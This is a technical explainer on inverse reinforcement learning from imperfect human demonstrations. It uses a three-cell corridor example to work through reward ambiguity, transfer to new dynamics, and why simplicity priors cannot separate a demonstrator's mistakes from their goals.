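# Learning reward functions from suboptimal human demonstrations

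## What does it mean to learn a reward from demonstrations?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, a computer tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. The input is a record of behaviour, such as two minutes of a person driving in a simulator, and the output is a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation a number, higher for better. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function, which an engineer writes by hand, and a computer then searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

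Writing a reward by hand is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane, distance from the kerb and other factors. Both could drive, but neither was confident he could specify how much weight each factor should get. Showing someone how to drive is much easier, but people drive, and do most other things, imperfectly.

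### A corridor with three cells

A demonstrator starts in cell 1 of a row of three cells and at each step presses a button, either "left" or "right". The cell they stand in is the *state*, and the button they press is the *action*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. Here they are all 0 or 1, because a press always moves the demonstrator one cell, unless a wall blocks the way and they stay put. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state. This demonstrator's policy is to always press "right", so they pass through cells 1 and 2 and then stay in cell 3.

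Suppose that cell 3 is worth 1 per step and the other two cells nothing. The *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions), with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ per step:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the demonstrator earns nothing for two steps, then 0.81, then 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 8.1.

We can also compute this expected return from the policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and action. For this demonstrator it is 1 for "right" in cell 1, 0.9 for "right" in cell 2, 8.1 for "right" in cell 3, and 0 for every "left". Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 8.1 again. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under *every* reward function.

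### The inverse problem, and why anyone would want to solve it

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of finding the reward function given the states, actions, dynamics and observed optimal behaviour. They treated the case where the observer knows the whole policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. In the corridor, the observer knows the layout and the buttons, sees 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, and has to infer three rewards. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 fit this behaviour, but so do many others, including zero everywhere.

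That statement depends heavily on the assumption of optimality. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts that Ng and Russell listed suboptimal agents among the important problems for later work.

A simpler option is to skip the reward and copy the actions. *Behavioural cloning* does this by training a model to predict which action the demonstrator would take in each state. This may well be enough if the goal is only to copy the demonstrator. There are three reasons to learn a reward instead.

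A learned reward can still guide a machine when its surroundings change. If the corridor is rewired so that "right" moves the demonstrator left, a cloned policy keeps pressing "right" and never leaves cell 1, whereas a machine that has learned that cell 3 is the good one can work out that it should now press "left". *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If the robot copies turns, it has no example to follow at a junction the expert never visited, but if it learns that the expert favours fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan its own route. Ng and Russell called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task.

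Learning a reward from demonstrations might also let a machine do better than the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, mention a novice guiding a robot's arm through a household chore, and experts at high-frequency trading or hard video games. These people know what they want to achieve but cannot quite do it. A machine with faster and more precise movements might, if it learns their goal without copying their mistakes.

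Finally, the goal may be to learn the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir, who gave IRL a Bayesian form, count eliciting people's preferences among its purposes. The standard of success is then much stricter than for imitation, because the reward must correctly describe what the person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong reward is harmless for imitation as long as it produces the right behaviour.

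### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, an IRL method has to assume something about how the reward produced that behaviour. This assumption is the *behavioural model*, and most of the literature uses one of three.

The oldest assumption, optimality, is that the demonstrator always takes a best action. Under this assumption, a single move left from cell 2 rules out the reward function that is positive only in cell 3.

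A more forgiving model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly ever after, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Every action has some chance, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The corridor, with its reward of 1 in cell 3, shows how this works out:

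| Where the demonstrator presses "left" | Return lost | Probability if β = 1 | Probability if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.81 | 31% | 1.7% |
| Cell 2 | 1.71 | 15% | 0.02% |
| Cell 3 | 0.90 | 29% | 1.1% |

A slip in cell 2 puts the demonstrator two steps behind instead of one, so this model gives it the lowest probability.

The remaining model is *maximum causal entropy*. It adds to the reward a bonus for being unpredictable, so that the demonstrator maximises

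$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H\big(\pi(s_t)\big)\Big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy (roughly, the randomness) of the policy $\pi$ in that state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as Boltzmann's, but with different values inside it. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values an action as though they would never slip again, while the maximum-entropy values allow for the randomness still to come. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with two train journeys. One is direct. The other involves several changes and is slightly faster, unless the traveller misses a connection. Someone who knows they are fallible may sensibly take the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures that.

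All three models are crude. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ observably from data that such models generate, and they consider a fully accurate model of human behaviour unattainable.

### Matching features, and what comes along with them

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without identifying the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ might record whether the car has just hit another one, or which lane it is in. The observer knows the features but not the weights. A policy's *feature expectations* $\mu(\pi)$ are the discounted sums of each feature over a trajectory, averaged over the policy's trajectories. They are a coarser version of the occupancy measure, and the policy's expected return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$.

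Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. Then, for any true weights $w^*$ of length at most 1,

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

The learner can find a policy that earns within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's reward without identifying the true reward function. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below $\epsilon$. A suitable random mixture of the collected policies then matches the demonstrator to within $\epsilon$.

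The method needs little data because the number of demonstrations its guarantee requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng approached the expert's performance with far fewer trajectories than methods that copied actions. One of them also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. In the style they labelled "Nasty", the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm's car hit other cars slightly more often than the demonstrator's had. The algorithm also mimicked the other four styles, although this was judged by eye because the experiment had no true reward to score against.

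One driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic, crashing into whatever was there. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reasonably gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81, but it also gave collisions a weight of 0.009, which makes crashing slightly rewarding. They state that their theory guarantees only the performance and nothing about the weights.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observed that the bound on the apprentice's performance is two-sided, so the apprentice does almost as well as the expert but also "almost as badly". A corridor demonstrator who dithers, visiting cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and then staying in 3, earns a return of 6.56 when 8.1 was possible. A policy that matches the demonstrator's time in each cell also earns 6.56, however long the computer runs.

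Syed and Schapire avoid this problem by telling the learner which features are good and which are bad, but not by how much. If time in cell 3 is good and time in cells 1 and 2 is bad, always pressing "right" beats the dithering demonstrator on all three counts, whatever the sizes of the weights. The learner can therefore choose that policy instead of matching the demonstrator. But somebody must supply the signs of the weights, because the demonstrations do not contain them.

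Maximum entropy IRL, in its original form, uses the same matching condition. Among all the distributions over trajectories with the demonstrator's feature expectations, it picks the most random. The resulting random policy is certainly tied to the demonstrator's level. But optimising the fitted reward without the randomness can produce better behaviour than anything the demonstrator did, provided the demonstrator's mistakes really were random, which they may not have been. Brown and colleagues' conclusion that this method also ties the learner to the demonstrator's level, even if it copes with occasional mistakes, therefore seems a little too strong.

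### Ways of falling short

A demonstration is *suboptimal* if the best possible behaviour would earn more under the demonstrator's own reward function. This can happen for several quite different reasons.

*Random slips* are the mildest kind of error. Someone heading for cell 3 occasionally presses the wrong button. Noise models are designed to handle these slips, which mostly average out with enough data.

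*Lack of skill* is different because the errors it causes need not be random. A demonstrator who wants to be in cell 3 but is too weak to push the stiff right-hand button fails the same way every time, so collecting more data only adds examples of the same failure.

A demonstrator with *false beliefs* acts sensibly on a wrong picture of the world. They could easily push the button, but they don't try because they think the door to cell 2 is locked.

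*Systematic bias* is a regular departure from how an ideal agent would weigh its options. The best-studied example is hyperbolic discounting, in which people weigh a short delay heavily when it is imminent and lightly when it is far off. Suppose cell 1 is slightly pleasant. A demonstrator with this habit may plan to stay for one more step and then set off, and make the same plan again at the next step. Another example is that people often care about risk, while most IRL methods assume they are indifferent to it. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that builds each of these habits into the behavioural model.

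An observer who records only the cells will see cell 1 repeatedly from the weak demonstrator, the misinformed one and the procrastinator. A method that assumes near-optimal behaviour will infer that all three like cell 1 best.

### Extrapolation as a hope and as a failure

Two terms with confusingly similar names describe what can happen when a machine takes a learned reward beyond the behaviour it came from.

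*Reward extrapolation* aims to learn, from poor behaviour, a reward that correctly scores behaviour better than any demonstrated. Brown and colleagues tried to do this with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) contains a theorem, for rewards that are linear in the features, on when a learner is sure to outperform its demonstrator. Informally, the demonstrator must be bad enough to leave room for improvement, the error in the learned reward must be small, and the learner must spend its time in roughly the same states as an optimal policy would.

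A learned reward can be wrong in states that the demonstrations did not cover, and this error can misdirect the machine as soon as the machine reaches one of those states. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, call this *reward extrapolation error* in offline IRL, where the machine has a fixed set of data and cannot try things out.

Suppose we remove the corridor's end wall and add a cell 4. The machine has learned that reward rises with distance from the entrance, which fits a demonstrator who always pressed "right", so it continues into cell 4. If the demonstrator wanted to get as far from the entrance as possible, the machine has extrapolated successfully and outperformed them. But the same demonstrations and learned reward would lead to an extrapolation error if the demonstrator wanted the heater in cell 3.

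## Why do many reward functions explain the same behaviour?

A demonstrator who wants to get far from the entrance and one who wants the heater in cell 3 press the same buttons. This is an example of *reward ambiguity*: many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. The problem doesn't come from mistakes. It remains when the demonstrator is perfect, or slips in a way the observer fully understands, and when the observer has unlimited data. (Not knowing how a demonstrator errs adds a further ambiguity, but assume for now that the demonstrator is optimal, or noisy in a known way.)

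### Changes that leave the behaviour alone

If every state pays the same, every policy earns the same and is therefore optimal, so a constant reward fits any optimal demonstrator at all. More generally, adding a constant $c$ to any reward function adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every return, which is $10c$ in the corridor, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. (This depends on the task never ending. If the demonstrator could walk out of the corridor, a bonus for each step would be a reason to stay.)

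Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking. The scale still affects how a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves, because doubling the rewards doubles the loss from each mistake and makes mistakes rarer. But the observer can infer the scale from the frequency of mistakes only if they already know $\beta$, because doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ produces exactly the same behaviour.

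*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from each step cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ from the next. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, so shaping changes the return of every trajectory from $s_0$ by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may alter the optimal policy.

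Shaping can make a reward function unrecognisable. For example, if the original reward is 1 per step in cell 3 and the potentials of the three cells are 8.1, 9 and 10, the shaped reward is 0 for moving right or staying in cell 3. It is −0.81 for staying in cell 1, −1.71 for going back from cell 2 and −0.90 for going back from cell 3. This new reward describes a demonstrator who dislikes turning back and enjoys nothing, including cell 3. That demonstrator behaves identically to one who enjoys cell 3, and makes each mistake equally often, because each penalty equals the return that the same wrong press loses under the original reward.

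Even more reward functions explain the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator, because rewards can also differ in any way that doesn't change the best action. For example, the penalty for going back from cell 2 could be 1.71 or 50, and the demonstrator would never go back in either case.

### The feasible reward set

The *feasible reward set* contains all the reward functions consistent with the demonstrations under stated assumptions. If the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows their policy $\pi$, these are the rewards under which no other action is ever better:

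$$R(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s')\;\ge\;R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a.$$

Here $P$ stands for the dynamics and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the demonstrator's policy. That return is a weighted sum of rewards, and the policy and dynamics fix the weights, so every condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

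*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised this set for rewards that depend only on the state. In that case, $R(s)$ appears on both sides of the optimality condition and cancels, as Oh derives in a university lecture, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The demonstrated action must then lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

Let the three cells pay $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Always pressing "right" is then worth $10r_3$ from cell 3, $r_2+9r_3$ from cell 2 and $r_1+0.9r_2+8.1r_3$ from cell 1. Comparing the two buttons in each cell gives three inequalities, one of which follows from the others, leaving

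$$r_3\ge r_2,\qquad r_1\le 0.1\,r_2+0.9\,r_3.$$

The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0.8, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0) all satisfy both conditions. Under the second, cell 1 is nearly as good as cell 3, but the demonstrator still leaves it at once. Under the third, the demonstrator only wants to get out of cell 1.

If rewards can depend on the button as well as the cell, there are six unknowns instead of three. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, set out an explicit recipe for this case. Every feasible reward has the form

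$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+A(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any set of numbers, one per state, and $A$ is zero for the demonstrated action and zero or negative for the others. The choice of $V$ is potential shaping again, and $A$ is the penalty for each action the demonstrator did not take.

The same recipe works for a noisy demonstrator, except that how often the demonstrator makes each mistake now determines its penalty. With Boltzmann rationality, $A(s,a)$ equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}$, so rarer actions in a state have larger penalties. In the corridor, this leaves three free numbers, whereas a perfect demonstrator leaves six, three of them restricted only in sign. A demonstrator who makes mistakes in a known way therefore reveals more about the reward than one who makes none.

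### Swapping the buttons

None of this matters to a machine that stays in the same corridor and only has to act well there. It matters when something changes. Take two reward functions:

- Reward A pays 1 per step in cell 3.
- Reward B pays 1 for each press of "right", in any cell.

"Always right" is optimal under both reward functions. If we swap the two buttons, as in the rewired corridor earlier, and start in cell 1, the best policy under reward A still reaches cell 3 and earns 8.1. The best policy under reward B keeps pressing "right", as a cloned policy would, so it stays in cell 1 and earns 0 under reward A.

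Slips would help an observer tell A from B. Under reward B, a wrong press loses the demonstrator 1 in any cell, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would slip equally often in every cell, whereas under A they would slip least in cell 2. But slips still don't identify a unique reward. Another reward, C, attaches the penalties from the shaping example to the button, so that pressing "left" loses 0.81, 1.71 and 0.90 in cells 1, 2 and 3, and pressing "right" loses nothing.

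| Reward | Chance of pressing "left" in cells 1, 2 and 3 (β = 1) | Best policy after the swap | Its return, by A's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31%, 15%, 29% | Goes to cell 3 | 8.1 |
| B | 27%, 27%, 27% | Stays in cell 1 | 0 |
| C | 31%, 15%, 29% | Stays in cell 1 | 0 |

No amount of data from the original corridor can distinguish reward C from A, yet C fails as badly as B after the swap. Potential shaping, which is safe under any dynamics, attaches the charges to moves, and in that form they would still send the machine to cell 3. Reward C attaches them to buttons instead, so that guarantee does not apply. In the original corridor, each button always produces the same move from a given cell, so an observer cannot tell whether the demonstrator minds the button or the move.

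### How much each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the three standard behavioural models. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward, so an outcome that never happens can have any reward. In the original corridor, pressing "right" in cell 1 never leaves the demonstrator in cell 1, so the observer cannot tell a penalty for moving from a penalty for pressing a button.

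As long as the environment stays the same, all the remaining reward functions rank all policies in the same order, so it makes no difference which one the learner picks.

An optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward. If the observer knows every optimal action in every state, the rewards that fit all have the same best policies, but (outside trivial cases) they can rank the other policies differently. If the demonstrator shows only some of the optimal actions, the rewards that fit may not even share the same best policies. For example, the reward (−1, 0, 0) fits a demonstrator who always presses "right", but it gives the same return for staying in cell 3 as for stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3. A machine that optimises this reward might step back and forth, and earn 4.26 by A's measure instead of 8.1.

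The results on transfer are much worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. If the distance is large, optimising one reward can produce a policy that does badly under the other. They prove that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even one state, some pairs of rewards that fit the behaviour are at distance 1 in the new environment. This holds for all three behavioural models and any observed behaviour. They give an example to explain why such a small change in the dynamics can matter so much.

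Suppose an agent walks on a slippery grid, where choosing "right" moves it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives +3 for moving straight right, −3 for moving straight left and 0 for every other move. A second gives −3 for moving straight right, +3 for moving straight left, +3 for either diagonal move to the right, −3 for either diagonal move to the left and 0 for moving straight up or down. Both average 1 for choosing "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down". On a grid that isn't slippery, the diagonal moves never happen, so the two reward functions are exact opposites.

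Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem whenever actions affect what happens next. Suppose an agent can go to a destination directly or through a halfway point, and we add 900 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the step after it. With $\gamma=0.9$, the two changes cancel. With $\gamma=0.95$, they add up to a loss of 50, and with larger numbers the loss can outweigh everything else in the reward function.

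These worst-case results show only that the behaviour cannot exclude a badly wrong reward, not that a learner would choose one. The second reward on the slippery grid is quite contrived, and a learner that favours simple rewards would probably not choose it. Skalse and Abate similarly argue that if true rewards tend to be simple and the algorithm fits a simple one, only the ambiguity among simple rewards matters. In the corridor, an observer who knew that the reward depended only on the cell could recover it, up to an added constant, from a noisy demonstrator's slips. But the observer would need another source for that knowledge. The button swap also requires only a preference for pressing "right", which is not contrived.

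### Watching the same person in different places

Watching the demonstrator under several dynamics also reduces the ambiguity. Each environment has its own feasible set, and the true reward must lie in all of these sets. A single demonstration in the swapped corridor rules out reward B, because a demonstrator who wanted to be in cell 3 would now press "left".

For a noisy demonstrator the effect is stronger. The recipe above leaves one free number per state in each environment, so two environments with the same reward give

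$$V_1(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)V_1(s')+A_1(s,a)\;=\;V_2(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)V_2(s')+A_2(s,a)$$

for every state and action. The observer knows the dynamics and can read $A_1$ and $A_2$ off the slips. In the corridor this is six equations in six unknowns, and solving them for the original and swapped buttons leaves only one freedom, an added constant. Two corridors are enough to eliminate rewards B and C and everything like them.

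Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) both found less ambiguity about the reward when they combined behaviour from several tasks, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Amin and Singh studied the problem in 2016. A year later, with Jiang, they showed that a learner can identify the reward if it chooses the tasks and sees the expert's whole policy in each. Cao and colleagues studied maximum-entropy demonstrators and rewards that depend on the state and action. For such demonstrators, two environments can be enough to identify the reward if their dynamics differ sufficiently.

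If the demonstrator is optimal and the reward depends only on the cell, the observer learns nothing from swapping the buttons, because the demonstrator walks the same path as before and the two inequalities do not change. The observer could better find out whether cell 1 is worth 0 or 0.8 by walling off cell 3 and seeing whether the demonstrator settles in cell 1.

### Choosing which environments to use

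Demonstrations are expensive, so it helps to choose informative environments before collecting them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for doing this. The method assumes a maximum-entropy expert whose level of randomness is known, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

The method measures how much the expert's best policy in each environment would change if the reward weights changed slightly. If changing the weights in some direction would not alter the policy, as with potential shaping, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the change. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in whichever environment would add the most information to what it has already collected.

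Villin and colleagues prove that, once the first phase is over, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the number of available environments. An environment outside the set has an additional error that more demonstrations do not reduce, because it comes from aspects of the reward that cannot be learned from any of the available environments.

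In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with random walls and three goals of different value. Choosing actively without the initial cycle, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The version with the initial cycle, which the proof covers, took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Without the cycle, the learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked off all the goals. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that no ordinary cell is worth more than another. Walling off cell 3 of the corridor works in the same way.

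Another experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones. When the ten training environments differed from one another to varying degrees, the worst loss after 100 demonstrations was 0.126 for active choice, 0.196 for cycling and 0.244 for IRL in one fixed environment. Behavioural cloning, also trained in a single environment, had a loss of 0.200. It also did better than single-environment IRL in the other reported comparison, with a loss of 0.151 against 0.182. In these tests, learned rewards transferred better than copied actions only when the learner had seen several environments, which counts against the usual argument that rewards transfer better.

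All of these environments were small enough to solve exactly. The method also requires someone who can change the dynamics and ask for another demonstration. This is realistic in a driving simulator or robotics laboratory, but not with a fixed archive of past behaviour.

### When there is only one environment

With demonstrations from a single environment, the learner needs more than the demonstrations to pick one reward from the feasible set. A common approach is to impose a *normalisation*, an extra condition that only one reward in the set satisfies. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) start from such a condition and ask how best to carry the estimated reward into an environment with different dynamics. In their simulation of sepsis treatment, they fix the reward of giving no treatment.

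The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the demonstrations, then treat it as given and plan in the new environment. Any error left over from fitting the reward carries over into the planning. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both stages together, and prove that, to a first approximation, this removes the direct effect of the fitting error. Errors in the estimated dynamics of the two environments remain.

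In the simulator, with 2,500 episodes of demonstrations and 25,000 from the new environment, the joint method estimated the value of each state (how good it is to be there) much more accurately, reducing the mean squared error from 83.4 to 6.7. But the resulting policy was hardly better at choosing actions, and its loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

Hao and colleagues say explicitly that they do not resolve the ambiguity, and a false normalisation can do harm. Suppose the observer of a noisy demonstrator in the corridor assumes, as its normalisation, that pressing "left" gives zero reward in every cell. Under reward A, this is false for cell 3. The only reward function that satisfies the assumption and fits the behaviour gives 0, 0.9 and 0.9 for pressing "right" in cells 1, 2 and 3. It works perfectly until someone swaps the buttons. The best policy under this reward function then moves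 back and forth between cells 1 and 2, collecting 0.9 on every return to cell 1, and never reaches cell 3. Better estimation would not help, because this example contains no estimation error.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average the candidate rewards. Returns are linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss over a set of candidates is the best policy for their average, or *centroid*. The feasible set is unbounded, so they must first restrict it to a bounded region. The usual restriction, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1, favours some demonstrator policies over others before any data are observed. They bound the values $V$ and penalties $A$ instead, which removes this bias.

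The free values $V$ are as likely to be negative as positive, so they cancel in the average and leave only the penalties. For an optimal demonstrator, after rescaling, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to any other action there. In the corridor, this is reward B. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta=1$, the corridor's centroid is reward C.

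Both lead to an optimal policy in the original corridor, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that they must whenever the behavioural model is correct. After the button swap, both leave the machine in cell 1. Lazzati and Metelli simulated almost the same test on a 10-by-10 grid where the arrow actions reverse direction, and found that the centroid policy tends to replay the expert's actions.

This policy is sensible for an observer who has no idea whether the demonstrator cares about places or buttons. Most people who watch someone walk to a heater do have an idea, and they would do better to use it. If they restrict the candidates to rewards that depend only on the cell, swapping the buttons does no harm, because the same cells are still worth reaching. They could not have learned to make this restriction from the demonstrations in the original corridor.

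## Can a demonstrator's mistakes be told apart from their goals?

So far, the observer has known how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, either perfectly or with random slips of a known kind. With real people, the observer doesn't know this. Someone who stays in cell 1 of the corridor may like it there, or may want to be in cell 3 and believe that the door to cell 2 is locked. The observer could work out the goal if they knew the person's beliefs and habits, or the mistake if they knew the goal, but they have to infer both from the same button presses.

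Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can tell a person's mistakes apart from their goals. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function fit the person if $p(R)=\pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy the person actually follows. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment's dynamics, so watching for longer would add nothing.

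### Any reward will fit

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. The proof is to choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. So even complete knowledge of what a person does doesn't rule out any reward function.

Take the corridor demonstrator who always presses "right". All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | What a machine does if it optimises this reward |
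|---|---|---|
| Optimal: makes the best choice | 1 per step in cell 3 | Goes to cell 3 |
| Indifferent: presses "right" whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each press of "right" | Always presses "right" |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each press of "right" | Always presses "left" and stays in cell 1 |
| Perverse: makes the worst choice | −1 per step in cell 3 | Keeps out of cell 3 |

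Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations *degenerate*. Anyone can write them down for any policy without understanding the demonstrator. The greedy planner's reward function gives a positive reward for doing whatever the demonstrator did. In the corridor, this function is reward B from the button swap.

Watching the demonstrator in a second corridor ruled out reward B earlier, but only because the observer knew the demonstrator was optimal. The second corridor does not rule out the perverse explanation, that the demonstrator hates cell 3 and always makes the worst choice for themselves. Such a person would walk to cell 3 in the swapped corridor and in any other, because the worst choice under a reward is always the best choice under its negative. Observing more environments reduces ordinary reward ambiguity, but does not necessarily reduce this kind.

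### Hedging does not help much

A machine that cannot identify the reward might still look for a policy that is tolerable under all of them. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $R$ is the return it gives up compared with the best policy, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^\pi_R$, measured from the starting state. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which holds for every policy $\pi$ the machine could choose:

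$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

For any reward $R$, the machine's regret under at least one of $R$ and $-R$ must be at least half the difference between the best and worst possible returns, measured by $R$. Its regret under $R$ is the gap between its return and the best possible return, and its regret under $-R$ is the gap between its return and the worst. These two gaps add up to the full difference, so at least one of them must be half of it or more.

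Suppose that rewards in the corridor lie between −1 and 1. If "right" gives a reward of 1 and "left" gives −1, the best policy totals 10 and the worst totals −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least 10 under some reward function consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further assumption.

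### Why simplicity does not settle it

A theory that allows any planner also allows absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, does not rule them out.

They measure the complexity $K$ of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. Suppose that someone has a program for any pair that fits, including the true one. One more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", gives a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and attaching a reward of zero. So for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

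$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and $c$ is the small cost of the extra instructions. The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The true explanation can therefore be at most slightly simpler than the degenerate ones. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so a preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

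Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so that favouring simplicity would count against it. Their arguments for this are mostly informal. One concerns anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A planner that matched our judgements about anchoring would have to contain the size of the effect for each product, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because no action is a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy one.

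They also cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. If so, a person's policy alone probably doesn't determine which of their actions count as mistakes.

Several other fixes also fail. Penalising long running times does not rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Selecting only for a simple reward favours the zero reward, and selecting only for a simple planner favours the greedy one.

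### Does the argument prove too much?

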